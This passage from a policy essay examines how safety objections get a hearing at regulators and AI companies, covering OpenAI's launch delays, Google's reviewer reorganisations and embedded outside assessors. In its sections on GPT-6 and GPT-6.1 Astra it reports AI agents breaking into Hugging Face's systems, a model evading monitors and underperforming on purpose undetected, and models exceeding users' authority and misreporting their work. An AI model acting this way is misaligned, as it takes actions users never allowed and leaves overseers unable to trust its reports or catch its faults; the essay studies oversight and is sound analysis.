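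Surveys suggest that fear explains at least some of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15 percent of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. The Union is a nonprofit that has long criticised the agency, but the agency's own figures also suggest fear. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in 2015, only 68 percent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Nearly 80 percent of the workforce typically answered these surveys, so a few angry people can't account for the result.

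People who had actually objected reported worse experiences. About three quarters of those in one survey said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and only 32 percent thought anyone had fully considered their views before the decision, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). These percentages are not very reliable, because few people file objections and those with a grievance may be more likely to answer. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union, conceded that one set of results from 2016 might come from a single person. The strongest evidence is that the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews.

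NASA engineers also leave objections unfiled. Hyde and colleagues described the damage done when a dispute drags on after a decision, which they said happens most often because nobody has filed a Formal Dissent to force a resolution.

A procedure also can't make managers listen. NASA had a formal route for dissent throughout the 2024 test flight of Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft whose faults disrupted this first mission with a crew. In the findings NASA published in February 2026, witnesses described yelling in meetings, colleagues who berated safety engineers with their microphones muted, and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was more troubled by the decision-making and leadership than by the hardware, Scientific American reported.

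### What a software company could adopt

A software company has good reason to copy the non-concurrence, because it applies before the decision is final. Reviewers usually want to change the version about to launch, though an opinion filed afterward may still improve the next one.

The easiest parts to copy are the agreed summary of the dispute and the written answer. At the imaginary video app, where 4 percent of test requests got past the self-harm filter, the head of trust and safety and the vice president would first write down together what they disagree about. They might agree on the 4 percent but not on whether a warning screen is enough. Three people from outside the product team, one of them chosen by the head of trust and safety, would then have five working days to advise a more senior executive, who would make the decision and give the reasons in writing.

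The launch should normally wait during those five days, since otherwise the product team could make the objection pointless by shipping before they end. The company would have to limit this right to objections about serious harm, because a company the size of Google launches too often to pause for every objection. A short form with a severity rating, like the NRC's, would help sort the cases. If reviewers used the process as rarely as NRC staff use theirs, the total delay would be small.

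An independent budget is harder for companies to copy. NASA can fund its Technical Authorities from outside the projects they oversee, but a small company may have only one product and one source of money. A larger company could at least take decisions about reviewers' pay and promotion away from the product's managers. Compared with a promise of no retaliation, this would more directly address the poor performance reviews that NRC staff complained about.

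Harrison also recommended an ombudsman, a neutral person who helps settle disputes informally. NASA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug company Pfizer all had one, so the idea can work in a competitive business. The FDA had also improved its staff survey results by making differing opinions much more visible. A technology company that didn't want to publish its disputes could still show employees a list of past objections and how executives answered them.

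Company reviewers have fewer places to take an unsatisfactory answer than government employees do. NRC employees can go to an inspector general or to Congress whether or not they use the formal procedure. A company could give its reviewers the right to take objections to the board's safety committee and present their own evidence, instead of having an executive summarize it. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* recommended that official channels for federal employees both protect those who use them and require leaders to respond. Companies would also need to do both, because a reviewer who is safe from punishment but never gets an answer still has a reason to go to the press.

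## Delaying or cancelling a launch on safety grounds

Between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI delayed or cancelled four launches and gave safety as at least part of the reason. The products were GPT-6 Astra, its successor GPT-6.1 Astra, an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and a model that anyone could download.

It's harder to tell whether reviewers caused these delays. A company can have several reasons to wait at once, such as a bad test result, a recent accident, a nervous investor or a shortage of engineers, and publicly citing safety usually makes the company look best.

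### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill. Astra, the company's next flagship model, was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company used the time to improve the isolation of its training systems and expand its monitoring.

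On August 7, OpenAI disclosed that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

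OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra was this dangerous, but it treated its uncertainty as enough reason to slow down. Waiting for proof could have let work continue while the evaluators argued. The slowdown also affected work inside the company, because the framework requires safeguards at this level even during development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company paused any internal use of Astra that didn't meet the new security rules until staff had fixed it.

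OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It was not yet clear which safeguards the launch would need.

Further testing confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a well-protected web browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

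On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that the company would release the model soon. Reaching the threshold triggers safeguards but does not ban a release. By then, OpenAI's protections had improved. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

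The release began on September 3 and followed the pattern of iterative deployment. Businesses got Astra first so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers would follow "in the coming days". A few days is little time to repair software, so the limits on the model itself probably mattered more. The released version refused to write even demonstration attacks, and business customers could use it only after an administrator switched it on, according to The Next Web (2026).

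Astra still had one weakness at release. OpenAI reported that day that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to, and could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI was somewhat reassured that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But when monitors are less reliable, the company has to rely more on tests of the model's own behaviour. Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of failures in those tests did not show that the model was reliable across settings.

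Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay lasted, because the company had not announced a launch date. Almost four weeks passed between the August disclosure and the release. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, Sam Altman said only that it had taken "some extra time" to meet the safety and alignment standards. OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28, and some smaller experiments for longer.

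### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and authority users had given it, or for how it told them about its work. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) carried Jain's statement along with a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception than its predecessor in internal tests and in some cases had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

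These faults are worse together. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours relies on its report to learn whether it did anything it shouldn't have.

Jain's statement is good evidence because it comes from the person responsible for the safety work and includes specific faults. But it describes kinds of behaviour, not particular tests, and doesn't include a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had chosen the pass mark before it saw the results.

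The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was about to hold its developer conference and had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The timing was convenient in one respect, because Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. OpenAI also had other products to offer. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the company introduced GPT-6.1 Sol and published a safety report on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26. A company can cancel a launch more easily when an earlier version can stand in, as with the fallback OpenAI had ready for GPT-4o.

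OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the replacement models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to the highlights reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

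This sounds a lot like one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault it had rejected in September, or GPT-6.2 may have been much better than the cancelled model but still worse than GPT-6 Astra. The highlights compare the new models only with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show which is true.

OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2. These may well help when a model exceeds its authority, because a monitor can stop the forbidden action. They probably help less when a model's report is incomplete, because there is no forbidden action to stop. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra "for your hardest projects", and those are the projects in which a user is least likely to notice that the report leaves out an obstacle.

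Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, drew a gloomier conclusion from the test scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so that similar scores from a newer model mean the developers are falling behind on safety. If this is right, a launch standard based on test results has to become stricter with each model to provide the same assurance.

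### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an adult mode that would allow erotic conversations. OpenAI delayed it twice and then shelved it "indefinitely" in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. OpenAI could still return to the idea later.

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan for "Adult Mode", and one member said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Employees also objected. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed the feature (discussed below).

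The problem with the age check was easier to measure. It mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If all of them had gone through the check and the error rate had held, it would have classed about 12 million minors as adults. Many of them would never have asked for erotica, but if one in a hundred had, about 120,000 minors would have been exposed to it in a week.

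A company can lower this error rate by making the check stricter, but a stricter check also mistakes more adults for minors, who then have to prove their age or go without the feature. No setting eliminates both errors, so somebody has to decide how many children the company will accept being mistaken for adults. A reviewer can force that decision by asking for a maximum rate in writing before the launch.

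OpenAI also had business reasons to drop the plan. It had shut down its video app Sora in the same week, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney had collapsed. The company was turning towards products for businesses and away from what it called "side quests", TechSpot reported. Investors also wanted to avoid legal trouble. TechSpot pointed to lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides, and to legal threats against Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, some of them minors.

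The explanations for the delays also changed. Earlier in March, OpenAI had reportedly postponed adult mode to work on higher priorities. Later that month, according to Android Authority, it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Both explanations can be true, but only the later one is about safety. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive, citing a Financial Times report based on anonymous sources.

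### The open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its open-weight model, later released as gpt-oss. Announcing the second delay, Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take. He added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's permission.

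This is a good argument for extra testing, because the product team can't give its usual answer that the company can launch small and fix problems later. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people who preferred the faulty one could keep using it.

Altman gave a safety reason only for the second delay of gpt-oss, so the first shouldn't count as a safety decision without separate evidence. The outside review of the model's worst-case tests gives some independent support to his account of the second delay.

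Competition gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a rival model, Kimi K2, in the week of the second delay, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. A strong rival can also give a company a reason to wait, so that it can improve a model that would look weak by comparison. But OpenAI denied that its model was weak. Its vice president of research, Aidan Clark, called the model's capabilities phenomenal and said the bar for an open release was high.

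### What made the difference

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Adult mode | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a written threshold? | Yes, and OpenAI had published it | Jain cited a "bar" but gave no pass mark | The safety framework doesn't cover this kind of harm | The framework applied, but Altman cited no threshold |
| Could OpenAI undo the release? | It could cut off access, but not reverse an attack | The same | It could remove the feature, but not reverse harm to a user | No |
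| Had similar harm already occurred? | Yes, at Hugging Face | Yes, at Hugging Face and in Australia's health database | Families alleged it in lawsuits over suicides | Altman cited none |
| Was there a business reason to wait? | Avoiding a second break-in, against strong pressure to compete | Weak, though an older model could stand in | Strong | Unclear |

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and adult mode without citing a published threshold, so a delay did not require one. A threshold did make the process easier to follow, because OpenAI had to slow down once it could not rule out the Critical level, and outsiders could read what it then had to do before release. But a threshold that sets the conditions for a launch also gives the product team a list to work through, and Astra came out within weeks. A threshold is therefore most useful to reviewers who want better safeguards, while those who think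 a product should not exist, as some of the adult mode advisers may have thought, need a different argument.

OpenAI gave irreversibility as its reason for caution only with the open-weight model. It could have released a version of each of the other products to a few users and withdrawn it if something went wrong. Withdrawing it would not have helped users already harmed, so a reviewer should ask separately whether the company can undo the release and whether it can undo the damage.

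Earlier harm, or a serious allegation of it, preceded three of the four decisions. By the time OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an OpenAI model had also accessed Australia's health system database. Four cases from one company can't prove a pattern, but it's plausible that executives take a warning more seriously after a similar harm has occurred. They also then have a business reason to listen, because a second incident would bring more lawsuits and government scrutiny. A reviewer may be more persuasive if they can honestly connect a new concern to a past incident.

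Reviewers can be credited with a delay only if the company would not have waited had they found nothing or kept quiet. Their strongest claim is to OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers raised concerns during testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). The announced reason matched what the tests had found, and the cancellation disrupted the company's plans. However, nobody has published who made the decision or whether any executive resisted it, so it may have been an easy one. The cancellation also doesn't show that the safety staff were content, because one of them resigned with a public warning the same week, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026).

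Reviewers deserve part of the credit for the Astra delay. Their evaluations raised the possibility of a Critical rating, and under the framework that result led OpenAI to pause work. But the Hugging Face break-in had already led OpenAI to stop some training and tighten its security, and without the break-in the same test result might have led to a shorter delay. As Semafor noted, OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI, so it is less likely to have invented a safety reason for waiting.

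This evidence doesn't show that the reviewers stopped adult mode. The advisers opposed it unanimously but had no power to block it, and OpenAI kept the plan until investors objected and the company's strategy changed. The advisers' warnings may have persuaded the investors, or given executives a respectable reason to abandon a project they no longer wanted. Altman's announcement about the open-weight model shows that OpenAI wanted more tests, but not that a reviewer had asked for them. Outsiders could check this if the reviewers' dated recommendation were published with the system card.

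## Adding roles and changing the review after a dispute

After a dispute over a launch, a company often changes its review. It may create a post, form a committee, move the reviewers to another department or invite outsiders in. These changes are easy to announce, and the announcement rarely makes clear whether the next objection will get a better hearing. Six questions help to find out:

1. Does the reviewer hold a decision right, or only give advice?
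2. To whom does the reviewer report, and what does that person want?
3. Does the reviewer have enough time before the launch?
4. Can the reviewer see everything the product team sees?
5. Are there enough staff and money for the work?
6. Can the people under review remove the reviewer?

One flaw in how a review is set up can undo several strengths. A reviewer who can veto a launch but sees only a summary will approve products that a better informed reviewer would stop. Even a reviewer with full access may learn not to look too closely if the product's vice president can reassign them.

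### Google's reviewers keep moving

Google has reorganised the people who judge the risks of its AI at least four times since 2021. That year, after the researcher Timnit Gebru left in a dispute, the company put its ethical AI team under Marian Croak, an engineering executive. Croak also took charge of employees working on fairness in products and reported to Jeff Dean, a more senior executive, according to The Verge's *Google is restructuring its AI teams after Timnit Gebru’s firing*.

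At the start of 2024, Google restructured its Responsible Innovation team, a small group in the global affairs division that checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported, citing four people familiar with the changes, that the team had also lost its leader. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone still had the power to refuse a project.

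Google gave a better explanation when it moved other teams later that year. It sent the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had already placed other responsibility teams in its central trust and safety group, where it was investing more in testing. Google argued in *Building for our AI future* that these moves made responsibility clearer at every level.

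The usual argument for spreading reviewers through a company is a strong one. A reviewer who sits with the engineers hears about a fault the week they discover it, when it is easy to fix, and often has no need to escalate. A central team may not see the product until close to launch. The drawback is that when the reviewer and the engineers can't agree, they may both report to a boss who wants to launch the product.

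Spreading the work also makes it hard to measure. Suppose a company dissolves a team of 30 reviewers and announces that 100 product staff now share the duty. If each of them spends two hours a week on review, the company has replaced 30 full-time reviewers with the equivalent of five. A company that says it has spread responsibility without reducing it should be able to report how many hours its staff spend on review.

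Staff cuts can also seem more significant than they are. The Star reported that while Gemini was producing problematic outputs, Google cut fewer than 10 people from a trust and safety team of about 250 and asked members of the team to stand by over the weekend to deal with the outputs. The timing looks bad, but a cut of less than 4 percent is very unlikely to have changed what the team could do.

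In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stopped being DeepMind's chief executive, and Google didn't replace him. Google said he was moving to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, but three anonymous engineers told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of the Journal's article. The move was part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google.

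Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which also relayed the Journal's reporting.

The worry about access is hard to dismiss, because Google itself argued in 2024 that reviewers work better close to the models. The worry about independence is less clear-cut. Global affairs doesn't build Gemini, so its managers have less reason than DeepMind's to resent a test that holds up a release. But they have to make Google's case to governments, and a finding that a model helps people make chemical weapons would make that harder. So they might pressure the team more over what it publishes than over what it tests.

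Google could settle much of this by saying whether the team still has a vote in DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which Google says approves model releases, and whether the team's members kept the same permissions on DeepMind's systems after the move. An administrator could check the permissions in an afternoon.

### One executive for research and safety at OpenAI

OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its researchers. Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that in July 2026 the head of safety was reportedly leaving and an executive in charge of both the research and safety teams was to take over the role.

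An executive who runs both research and safety can take 20 researchers off a new project to repair a fault, whereas a head of safety could only ask for this. The joint executive also can't treat the fault as another department's problem. But the same person is now responsible for both how fast the models improve and whether they are safe. When the two teams disagree, that person may settle the dispute without the chief executive or the board hearing of it.

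The record since July is short and mildly encouraging. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Saachi Jain, then head of safety systems, explained the decision. Having one executive over both research and safety therefore did not prevent at least one costly refusal, and a senior specialist still ran the safety work. A dispute in which that executive sided with research and the safety staff wanted to appeal would be a better test.

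They might appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A board committee tends to know only what executives choose to report. OpenAI has begun to address this weakness through Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is about to assess the company's tests and will give the committee its full findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab must first take a complaint about its access to its contact at OpenAI, but it can go directly to the committee if the normal escalation isn't enough. OpenAI's own reviewers should have the same right in writing.

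### Letting software approve the easy launches

If reviewers are short of time, a company can automate part of the review. The product team fills in a questionnaire, software sorts the answers by risk, and a person reads only the difficult cases. Google's questionnaires already assign a reviewer automatically, and letting the software approve a launch would be a small further step.

Suppose the company behind the imaginary video app makes 1,000 changes a month and its software approves 900 of them. The reviewers can now spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 100, which is an improvement. But if the software misjudges 1 in 100 of the changes it approves, nine risky changes reach users every month without anyone having read them. Whoever wrote the questionnaire and set the cut-off for risk now in effect holds the decision right over those 900 changes. If that person works for the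 product team, the team controls most of its own review.

The company can check the software by having reviewers read a random sample of its approvals. If they read 50 a month, they have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the misjudged changes in any one month and a 78 percent chance over three months, so finding none in the first month is weak evidence that the software is making good decisions. Reviewers should also be able to pull any launch out of the automatic queue, since product teams soon learn which answers lead to a quick approval.

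### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Outsiders tested AI models long before companies adopted this arrangement. For example, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But outside tests often used the final version, shortly before release.

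Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, pointed out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before any final version existed. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally for months before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by sending questions to a finished model.

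In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but the two companies then announced rather different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Having an outsider read the material and publish a conclusion is a compromise between publishing everything and asking the public to trust the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company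 equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the four at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
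|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| What it can publish | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | Two reports | One report, without results on models that only OpenAI uses |
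| What the company can have removed | Material in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they limit its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's categories include customer data, communications with lawyers and details of how it builds its models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic decides what falls into them. Apollo's terms come from quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the team and its four months of work.

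METR is assigned to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than a report written for the public.

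In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

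OpenAI's answer is fair for a first attempt, and the assessors describe the work as a pilot. The rules on talking to staff are a bigger problem for anyone with an objection. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

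A safety researcher whose manager has rejected an objection would therefore have to tell the company before approaching an assessor. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees, which helps when the assessor already knows whom to ask for. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. In principle, that gives Anthropic's reviewers a new place to take an objection.

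### The six questions applied to METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a good case for a full test because it has already produced a substantial report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

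METR has no decision right, so it can't stop a launch or order a repair. Anthropic is free to release a model on the day METR publishes a damning report. But METR has some influence through publication. In May 2026, after reviewing part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with its updated review. Changing a report is easier than delaying a product, but it is still a correction that the company's internal process hadn't made.

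METR's staff have a better reporting line than an employee would, because they answer to METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it did accept free use of the company's models. METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it can probably risk annoying an AI company. Personal ties are harder to remove. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

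In the November assessment, for example, one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Disclosure is a reasonable remedy in a field where the people who understand the work often know each other, but a waiting period before an assessor could join the company would make it stronger.

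METR had more than eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, which was enough time to do serious work. However, its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on October 20 and November 5, too late to affect any launch that relied on the August text. An assessor needs a different schedule to influence a launch than to explain a company's progress to the public.

The arrangement has proved most useful and most frustrating on access to information. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, though less than twofold. METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated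 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but only someone with both versions could see how much it left out.

But Anthropic also dropped a planned check by METR halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. That division is directly relevant to the fifth question because safety researchers need computing power to run their tests.

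The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. This is a legitimate worry, and an assessment of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain a lot of such information. Redactions were less of a problem in earlier reviews. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) counted five redactions and judged that disclosing the redacted material would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

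The right to redact any non-public information is also much broader than the categories Anthropic announced in October. METR began the assessment two months before that announcement, so it may have worked under older terms. The next report should show which terms apply.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the assessment and held about 15 interviews, and six people now have access. That staffing is probably enough to examine one or two questions well, but not to watch every launch. Gyges thought METR had too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

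Anthropic can also end the arrangement, which is the arrangement's greatest weakness. The company has compared METR's team with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't send its examiner home after a bad report. Gyges pointed out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. That worry can soften a report even if nobody at Anthropic makes a threat. Anthropic has set a target date of December 15, 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence. A law guaranteeing access would do more to fix this weakness than any promise from the company.

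So METR has good access and a sound reporting line, but no decision right and no protection against removal. It can tell the public things about Anthropic that they would not otherwise learn, but it can't replace a reviewer with the power to stop a launch.

### What a year should show

By October 2027, outsiders should be able to tell whether METR's presence has changed anything at Anthropic. The signs in the table are specific enough for METR or a journalist to look for.

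| Question | Signs of a real repair | Signs of little more than a new title |
|---|---|---|
| Decision right | Anthropic delayed or changed a launch after a dated objection from METR | METR objected, and every launch went ahead unchanged |
| Reporting line | METR still takes no payment and sets a waiting period before its assessors can join Anthropic | Assessors take jobs at Anthropic soon after favourable reports |
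| Time | METR delivered its findings before the launches they concerned | The findings came out months later |
| Information | METR finished the check on computing power and found most redactions justified | Anthropic dropped more checks or again removed most of the key evidence |
| Staff | The team grew along with the number of models | The same six people covered twice as many models |
| Removal | A law or long contract limits when Anthropic can end access | Access shrank after a critical report |

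The assessors should also use the same methods each year. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. If METR changes its measure in 2027, a better score may reflect the new measure rather than an improvement.

A company's own reviewers can track the share of their objections that lead to a change, but a year of counts may not show whether a reorganisation helped. Suppose reviewers raise 40 serious objections in the year before a reorganisation, and 12 of them change a launch. If they raise 40 again the next year, about 21 would have to succeed before chance became an unlikely explanation for the rise (by the usual one-in-twenty standard). A rise from 12 to 16 might be luck. The share could also rise because the reviewers had become more cautious and raised only the objections they expected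 to win.

One well-documented case can therefore be better evidence than the annual figures. The most convincing case would be one in which a reviewer objected in writing, before the launch date, to a product that executives badly wanted to release, and the company delayed the launch as a result. If a company can't produce one such case after a year of launches, even in confidence to its board, its reviewers either work on unusually safe products or have little power.

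Anyone offered a safety post after a dispute can ask the company the six questions before accepting. The answers should be in writing, and the one about removal should name the person who can end the appointment. The candidate can also ask to speak to the last person who held the job or, if the post is new, to the reviewer whose objection led the company to create it.

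## Resigning: exit terms, public statements and later work

A reviewer who has lost an argument over a launch can stay and argue about the next one, or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining in the hope of changing it "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work.

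Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses those who would have complained most effectively. He also noticed that leaving an organization doesn't protect anyone from harm it does to the whole public. Parents who move their child out of a bad school still have to live among the people it educates. Similarly, a researcher who thinks a product endangers everyone is no safer after quitting, and may stay to limit the damage or leave to fight the company from outside.

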